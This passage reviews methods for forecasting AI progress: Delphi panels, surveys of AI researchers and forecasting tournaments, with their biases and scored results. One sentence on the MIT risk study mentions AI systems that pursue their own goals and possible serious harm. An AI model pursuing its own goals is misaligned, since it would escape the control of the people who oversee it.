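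The total has no obvious baseline either. Survey organisers pick topics that already look plausible, so a person who answered "yes" to every one would also have been right about two thirds of the time. Because the Japanese government used the surveys to set research priorities, some forecasts may have come true partly because they attracted funding. That may have been the surveys' main benefit for policy, but it makes them weaker evidence that experts can forecast.

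### Delphi studies of AI

A 2025 review by Alon and colleagues covers 13 Delphi studies of the future of AI from 2014 to 2024. According to *Strategic equity compensation*, an article on company pay that discusses uses of the method, these studies dealt with ethical norms for AI, the effect of automation on employment, and principles for handling data. The studies are hard to score partly because ethical norms can't turn out true or false, and forecasts about employment can be checked only if they give a date and a figure.

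Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, found that Delphi studies of AI have mostly focused on particular sectors, such as health care, education and manufacturing. The intensive-care study is typical. Data scientists and clinicians considered how hospitals should divide tasks between people and AI, and agreed about most of them. This result is useful to hospitals but is little help in forecasting when AGI will arrive.

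Ojanen and colleagues ran a *policy Delphi*, a variant meant to map disagreement instead of reducing it. In 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. New members could join halfway, and the panel was not given the full first-round results. The study therefore can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and its organisers didn't intend it to.

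Panel members rated policies on how desirable and how probable they were, and they considered some of the most desirable ones, such as a larger role for citizens, less likely to happen. One item stated that the EU would establish new ways for citizens to take part, such as citizen panels. The statement has no deadline, and members rated it on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so nobody could calculate a Brier score for it.

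A panel that fails to agree can still be informative. The panel in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reached no clear consensus after three stages. Writing about AGI forecasting in general, Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement is more valuable to decision-makers than consensus, provided the decision-makers learn whether the experts differ over facts, theories or values. A policy Delphi is one of the few methods designed to draw out this kind of disagreement.

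Most of these panels include few people who build advanced AI. The panel run by Ojanen and colleagues had two members from industry in the first round and one in the second. Ipsos, which ran a Delphi on AI and skills for the British government, at least began with 22 hour-long interviews with specialists in early 2024. Interviews let experts raise points that the organisers would not have thought to ask about.

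### A panel on how to forecast AI

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a Delphi to decide what researchers who forecast AI progress should study. They invited 32 experts, mainly in economics, technology forecasting and AI forecasting, and 15 accepted. The first questionnaire had four open questions: whether forecasting AI progress could be a well-defined subject, and which questions, methods and neglected topics deserved attention.

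Four facilitators merged similar answers and sent the summary back for comment. Twelve of the 15 then scored the resulting questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. There was only one round of scoring, so the scores could not converge.

The panel gave its highest importance score, 4.62, to the problem of how to validate forecasts of AI progress. The question of how well long-term forecasting can work, which affects how far predicted dates for AGI can be trusted, scored 4.1 for importance but only 2.13 for the feasibility of answering it.

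Combining statistics with judgement scored highest for importance among the methods, at 4.52, and extrapolating trends scored 4.07. Delphi scored 3.69, prediction markets 3.18 and forecasting tournaments 2.99. Only seven or eight people scored each of these last three methods, and their scores varied widely, so Delphi's lead over the other two could easily be chance. Tournaments have since become a major source of AI forecasts.

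Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggested that experts could use Delphi to agree on specific, near-term questions for other forecasters to answer. Organisers could compare these questions with those that forecasting platforms produce in other ways. This approach would use the experts' technical knowledge without relying on them for accurate probabilities.

### Delphi without rounds

A conventional Delphi takes months, and AI can change a lot in that time. In 2006 Gordon, who had run the 1964 study with Helmer, and Adam Pease described a faster version called *Real-Time Delphi*. Members answer on a website and immediately see the group's current answers and reasons. They can revise their answers as often as they like until the organisers close the study.

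The Millennium Project, a think tank that Gordon co-founded, has used this version for several studies of AI. In one, about 300 experts considered work and technology up to 2050, and their average forecast for worldwide unemployment in that year was 24%. A later study asked more than 200 people to assess possible rules and institutions for governing AGI. It covered what governments should do, so it provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

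In a faster Delphi, someone who joins late may see the group's average before forming an opinion, so the organisers lose the independent first answers that a conventional Delphi collects. People who join early see few arguments unless they come back, and busy people often don't.

Delphi forecasts of unemployment can also depend heavily on the panel and the question. *2023/2024 Study on Future Societal Scenario for 2025–2040* (2025), from the business school SBS, combined a Delphi with a probability model and forecast a high probability that AI-induced unemployment would reach 40–50%. That is about twice the Millennium Project panel's figure, and ten years earlier. The members of each exercise may have agreed with one another, but at least one of the forecasts must be badly wrong.

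### Three rounds with 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger Delphi, organised from MIT, in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI. Direct invitations and colleagues' nominations reached 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. The other panellists came through professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. The study lists the type of employer for 227 of them, of whom only nine worked for a leading AI company.

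The first round took place in September 2025 and the other two in October and November. Members saw histograms of the group's answers, along with the comments and summaries of them, and could then revise their own answers. In total, 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds. Members rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

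Each expert rated severity by dividing 100 points among five outcomes, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. This method records each expert's uncertainty, which a single rating would hide. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of 21.5% if organisations carried on as usual and about 12% if they took pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

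Some members argued with each other in their comments. One wrote, "I do not think some of the other experts are appreciating" users' role in producing toxic content. Another was surprised that so few colleagues considered the arts and recreation sector at high risk from such content. At least these two members had read the feedback and not simply adopted the majority view.

The main results give the panel's final ratings but not how far the panel as a whole moved between rounds. Other researchers could calculate this from the public data, but they would need to allow for the fact that Saeri and colleagues filled in each member's earlier answers in the later rounds to save them effort. This made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so stable ratings might reflect fatigue as much as conviction.

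For ratings from 1 to 5, the study defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median and more than a certain share matching it exactly. The methods section gives that share as 60%, but the supplement gives it as 50%. Experts reached consensus in 81% of cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about the extremes.

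This pattern results partly from how medians work. A median of 5 on a five-point scale requires more than half the panel to choose 5, so it always passes the supplement's 50% test. A median of 3 can occur even when hardly anyone chose 3. Experts may well agree more about extreme cases, but this test exaggerates the difference.

The written reasons helped identify bad questions. In their comments on risks to the welfare of AI systems, many members showed that they didn't know how to apply a scale of harm to humans to a machine. Without those comments, their low ratings could have been mistaken for a judgement that the subject was unimportant. Saeri and colleagues left the ratings out of their main charts, whereas researchers who collected only numbers would probably have published them.

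Scoring the forecasts in 2030 will be awkward. The scale has a gap, since losses of $50 billion are too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Several risks overlap, so an AI-assisted cyberattack might count under more than one. Scorers would also have to decide how much of the damage AI had caused.

### Language models as facilitators

Summarising hundreds of comments is slow, and a facilitator who does it badly can distort the debate, so organisers have begun to use language models instead. In the MIT study, a model summarised the comments on each topic. The summary on AI systems that pursue their own goals included both predictions of serious harm and the view that current systems have no real goals. Members could check it against all 12 underlying comments, though a busy person may read only the summary. The study had no comparison group without AI summaries, so their influence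 on the ratings is unknown.

*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes that AI do much of the synthesis under an expert facilitator, so that a small panel of senior specialists could replace one of 100 or more people. Conventional summaries often lose the conditions that experts attach to their answers, such as "by 2035, unless chip exports stop", and the proposal responds to this problem. But a small senior panel loses much of the variety that makes feedback useful.

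The early tests mostly measure speed and agreement. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* describes experiments in which panels with AI members agreed faster, and one in which GPT-4 drafted consensus proposals more quickly than earlier models. Faster agreement is welcome when a committee is writing medical guidelines, but it may be a drawback in a forecast, because human panels already converge too easily for the wrong reasons.

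### Language models as panellists

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) replaced expert comments with text from language models to explore the future of generative AI. The researchers reported that this captured varied viewpoints and avoided respondent fatigue. However, a model's training data ends at a fixed date, which is a particular handicap in forecasting a field that changes every month.

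*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 simulated experts. All were copies of one small model, GPT-4o mini, told to play 40 different roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The roles may produce different arguments, but the copies learned from the same data and are likely to share the same errors, no matter how many there are. A model playing an economist also lacks the knowledge human economists have that never reached the internet.

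*Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* tested ChatGPT in several roles, including as a "clone" of a particular expert and as a judge of scenarios. It found that ChatGPT could add new perspectives to a panel but not replace individual experts. Current models know far more than that early one, but they still can't report what someone has seen inside a laboratory or a ministry.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested more directly whether reading each other's reasons makes models more accurate. Each model made a forecast, read the forecasts and reasoning of two others, and then decided whether to revise its own. The models were instructed not to feel obliged to change their forecasts, a precaution against the conformity seen in human panels. On about 200 questions with known answers, the exchange reduced the error of groups of three different models by about 4% when all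 had the same background information. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

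## One-off surveys of AI researchers

Survey respondents answer once and never see each other's reasons, so an organiser can question thousands of people in a few weeks, much faster than with a Delphi panel. The most widely quoted expert forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive come from these surveys.

The newest surveys are mostly cited for findings other than AGI dates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a survey of 475 people published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. For dates, the latest large survey that Sarma and colleagues could cite in early 2026 was the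 one AI Impacts ran in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 was released. The familiar date of 2047 comes from that survey. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

### The main surveys

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series, and most of them thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) counts eleven more surveys between 2006 and its own. The table shows the most cited surveys, with the year by which the pooled or median answer gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence.

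| Year of survey | Who answered | Response rate | Threshold | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 authors from two machine-learning conferences | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2018 | 164 people at three AI conferences | 40% | 90% of paid tasks, at a typical person's level | 2043 |
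| 2018 | The same people | 40% | 99% of paid tasks, at a typical person's level | 2068 |
| 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | 17% | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 15% | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The 2012–13 survey is Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Critics soon objected to its sample. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, about two thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni offered this as a rebuttal, but the two surveys conflict less than they seem to. HLMI is a less demanding milestone than superintelligence, and Müller and Bostrom's most-cited researchers gave a median date of 2050 for it, which was also more than 25 years away.

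AI Impacts ran the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 with mostly the same questions. Respondents' forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also widened its sample from two venues to six, so some of the change could come from asking different people.

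*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports on a late 2019 survey that recontacted a small group of people who had answered in 2016. Their pooled date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but in a group that small the change could be due to chance. Forecasts for several nearer milestones, however, became earlier over the same period.

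### Several levels of automation

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee avoided terms such as AGI and asked what share of "human tasks" AI could do, meaning all the distinct tasks people are currently paid to do. They also distinguished between many specialised systems that could do the tasks between them and one broadly capable system that could do them by itself. Each respondent estimated the number of years until each outcome had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened.

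| What AI can do | Median answer for a 50% chance | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, many systems | 10 years | 22 years |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 25 years | 65 years |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 32.5 years | 61 years |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 50 years | 78 years |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 50 years | 106 years |

By the median answers, going from 90% to 99% of tasks takes as long as reaching 90%. Forecasts for "every task" therefore depend largely on the last few tasks, which may matter least to an employer or a minister.

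The mean date by which many AI systems could collectively do 90% of tasks is later than the mean date for a single system. This order is impossible, because if one system can do the tasks, AI collectively can too. A few enormous answers probably caused the reversal, since respondents could type any number. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated anything over 5,000 years as "never", and 15 of the 164 respondents gave at least one such answer.

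Respondents also estimated the share of tasks that AI could do at fixed dates. Their median estimates were 21.5% in 2018, 40% five years later and 60% after ten years. Linear interpolation between the last two figures puts 50% at seven and a half years, but the same respondents gave a median of ten years when asked directly when AI would reach 50%. This discrepancy is small compared with those in the AI Impacts surveys.

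### Tasks and occupations

For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

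An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI. Yet the survey's estimates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, 69 years later. Earlier surveys also found a gap, of 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

The earlier questions may explain much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The occupation group forecast when machines could replace workers in particular jobs just before considering all jobs. In 2016 respondents put the automation of AI research nearly 90 years away, and anyone who has just given an answer like that can hardly give an earlier date for every occupation. The task group was not asked about particular jobs first and may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one.

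Respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction, because the word "occupation" brings to mind employers, unions and licences in a way that "task" does not. Even careful readers such as Sarma and colleagues make this mistake, describing the full-automation estimate as one that requires economic deployment, which the question told people to disregard. A smaller difference is that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

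Polarised opinion widens the gap further. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the probabilities researchers gave for full automation by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. When opinion splits like this, the pooled probability rises very slowly around 50%, so a modest change in the number of sceptics can move the 50% date by decades.

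We can't tell from the survey how much each of these factors contributed. But researchers with a settled view of when machines will surpass people would not shift it by 69 years because a question was worded differently. Many of them probably worked out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question brought to mind. Adamczewski notes that one could call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". The 2047 date is a fair summary of the replies to one question, but 2116 is about as good a summary of what the researchers think.

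Readers seldom see both dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both.

### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. The other half gave the chance of the event within fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group's median forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The second group's median was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40, so asking for probabilities instead of years pushed the 50% forecast back by about two decades.

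This effect doesn't appear in every survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both forms of question to ask AI researchers and the public when an AI would have experiences of its own, and found no significant difference between the two forms. Researchers who gave dates had a median of 2050 for a 50% chance. Those who gave probabilities had medians of 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, which is consistent with that date. However, the answers varied so widely that the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

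Open questions can give different results from questions that ask for a number. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of that question. A team at University College London later put an open question to more than 4,000 researchers. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers suggest researchers are not concerned. Both results may be right, because someone can give 5% when asked for a number and still not raise the subject unprompted.

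### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2023 survey's estimate of 2047 by fitting a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, averaging the curves and taking the year in which the average reached 50%. The estimate could therefore be 2047 even if no respondent gave that year.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, often because the curve matched two answers but missed the third. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting minimised squared error, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and 99%, although it is a far larger change of opinion at 99%.

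Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that matched all three answers exactly, and the pooled result hardly changed. Using Weibull curves or a different measure of error also made little difference. The original choice of curve badly distorted some individuals' views but did not produce the headline date.

The pooling rule matters more. Taking the median probability in each year instead of the mean lowers the estimated probability of HLMI at early dates and raises it at late ones, so the group looks more certain. The table compares the original method with Adamczewski's preferred version, which also combines the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight.

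| Answers used | Pooling rule | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The second row shows 2110 instead of the published 2116 because Adamczewski reran the calculation with new code. Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 probably comes from including the occupation answers, since the raw medians for tasks alone point to a year between 2043 and 2063. The change at the early end may matter more to a planner. The year with a 20% chance moves from 2031 to 2048, so a government might leave the problem to its successor instead of treating it as urgent.

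Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it partly for convenience. The geometric mean of odds fails on these data because many people's curves reach 0% or 100%. Averaging the years also fails, because the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

These pooled dates don't show how much respondents disagreed. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers ranging from 4% to 75%. The narrow band around the average curve in the published graphs shows how precisely the survey measured the average. Readers could mistake it for the range of expert opinion, which would fill most of the graph.

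### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also asked about nearer-term achievements, and some of those forecasts can now be scored. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports forecasts for 32 milestones, collected in 2016. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. The last column gives the dates of public demonstrations, so the milestones may have become feasible somewhat earlier.

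| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019, judging by wins over leading professionals |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by December 2026 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021–22 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | By 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2022–23 |
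| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2060 | 2026 for the proofs, less clearly for choosing what to prove |

Researchers expected AI to take longer than it did to write, program and do mathematics, but they were too optimistic about robots folding laundry. They expected robots to reach that milestone before AI could do simple programming, and it is still unmet four years after its forecast date.

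The last two rows need care because a milestone forecast for 2050 can already have arrived early but can't yet be late. Any list made in 2026 will therefore include some milestones that arrived much earlier than forecast and none that arrived much later. The forecasts did respectably on the five milestones due by the end of 2026. Poker arrived about on time, the three involving text or code arrived roughly one to four years early, and laundry is late. The forecast for the Putnam competition is still a bad miss, because 25 years is far too long to be explained by this bias.

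In 2023, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by itself. Coding agents could do both by 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that AI experts had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months.

Correcting the HLMI date by the same amount would be rash, because HLMI requires every task, including physical ones, and researchers were too optimistic about the one physical milestone in the table. The record is a much better reason to expect an earlier date than survey respondents gave if the threshold covers only work done on a computer.

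### Who answers

Some surveys included many people who study AGI, and they tend to think it is near. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from an AGI conference and only 29 from the list of most-cited AI authors. The AGI group's median date was 2040, and the most-cited authors' was 2050. In the 2018 survey, people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates for all five levels of automation, and were more certain of them, than people at the two general conferences.

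Forecasts from groups outside research can differ more. Walsh's two groups of experts gave medians of 2061 and 2065 for HLMI, while readers of an online article about a poker program gave 2039. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X expected HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, very soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years.

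*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the extinction question to people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The altered wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but the audience's interest in the topic probably explains much of it.

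AI Impacts has a better sampling method than any of these because it invites everyone who published at the chosen venues. It also kept its invitations vague about the content and paid respondents in 2023, to encourage people without strong views on AGI to take part. Most demographic groups replied at similar rates. This is good evidence against some kinds of bias, but people of the same age, country and seniority can still differ in how much they care about the future of AI.

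With a 15% response rate, even a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents would matter. In 2023, respondents who were asked for probabilities gave an average chance of about 35% that HLMI would arrive within 20 years. If the people who didn't reply would have said 20% on average, the figure for everyone invited would be 22%. Their views are unknown, and the 35% could equally be too low if the researchers closest to the most advanced systems were too busy to answer.

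The results also depend on who replies. In 2016 respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, so a change in where conference authors come from could move the pooled date even if nobody changed their mind. Opinion may also differ by employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, a growing share of the conference authors who answer these surveys will judge AI progress without having seen the best models.

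## Repeated panels and forecasting tournaments

Repeated panels and forecasting tournaments question the same people several times and score their answers as the outcomes become known. A one-off survey can't show who changed their mind, and its organisers seldom check later which respondents were right. The Forecasting Research Institute has run several of the largest panels and tournaments on AI. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, led the work that first identified superforecasters.

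### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Some of the 172 questions concerned the next few years and others the rest of the century. Participants went through four stages:

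1. Each person made forecasts alone and wrote down reasons.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers combined the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read another team's forecasts and arguments, and members could revise their answers a last time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had an incentive to be accurate and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so they gained nothing by persuading others of something false.

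*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements and "minimal convergence of beliefs" after a four-month tournament. The widest gap was over AI. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In Delphi panels, by contrast, members often move towards the group's median whether or not they have learned anything.

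In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. Neither group changed its views much during the study. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20, so people can evidently agree about what AI will do by 2030 and still disagree about what follows from it.

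### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the participants' accuracy. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and these experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

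On AI, both groups had expected too little. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions from 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

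These are not four independent failures, because all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly.

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but this may be due more to general optimism about their own subjects than to special insight. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did.

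Two simple rules were a harder test. One predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The institute found no significant relation between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. A larger set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

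### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The 2022 tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it couldn't record how participants reacted to the release. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it questions the same people about once a month. The panel had 339 experts at launch. Murphy and colleagues sought people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

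About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the public participants had been especially active in earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to match the US population. This can correct for differences in age or education, but probably not for an unusual interest in forecasting.

Not every LEAP panelist answers every survey. *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, of whom 97 worked at policy institutes, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 came from industry. Differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant in the first three waves, so the mix of professions probably has little effect on the overall results.

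When a question asks for a number, panellists give *quantile forecasts*. Each gives a middle value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. They usually also give a low value, with a 25% chance that the true figure is below it, and a high value, with a 25% chance that the true figure is above it. For the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the median expert's middle value was 18% and the median low value was 9%.

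The background information can affect such answers. For this question, panellists saw an estimate that people used AI in 2% of work hours in late 2024. The economists who produced that figure later revised it, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. A panellist who expected use to grow ninefold would have answered 18% based on the first figure and 37% based on the second.

Panellists also explain their answers, and the experts' explanations average 92 words each. These explanations can reveal disagreements between panellists whose forecasts are similar. In the fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* found that some panellists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies increase their revenue without hiring. A planner would want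 to know which of these explanations a forecast rests on, because valuations and construction could fall sharply if they reflect a bubble.

### How much the experts disagree

Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in the forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts all agreed, a typical pooled forecast would still be about 70% as wide.

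The experts disagreed widely on some questions. A quarter of them thought medicines discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter put the share below 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions.

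Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed with each other. Where they differed in the first three waves, the superforecasters usually expected slightly less progress, as they had in 2022. Both groups underestimated AI in 2022 and again in 2025, so their agreement did not ensure accuracy, even though one group knows AI and the other has a record of accurate forecasts.

### The 2025 forecasts and what happened

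FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert in LEAP expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the benchmark's first three tiers, which exclude the hardest problems. The median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, a LEAP panellist, reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only about a quarter of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

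The same thing happened with programming. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure shortly after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth about 7 percentage points. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the best models had solved one each when the panel answered, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%, which would be eight.

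Todd gives two reasons for being too cautious in some of these forecasts, and they may also apply to other panellists. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also treated low benchmark scores as if they would rise by a fixed number of points, although steady progress tends to multiply them. A rise from 2% to 4% therefore suggests a later rise from 10% to 20% more than one from 10% to 12%.

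Forecasts of AI's use and effects were more accurate. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by 2026, and there was none.

### The Millennium Prize question

In its second wave, LEAP asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics and offered a prize for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, while a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and a quarter gave less than 30%.

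AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that had put this kind of achievement around 2054.

However, neither result counts yet under LEAP's rules. Dan Mayland, who also worked on LEAP, explains these rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay institute must have recognised the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

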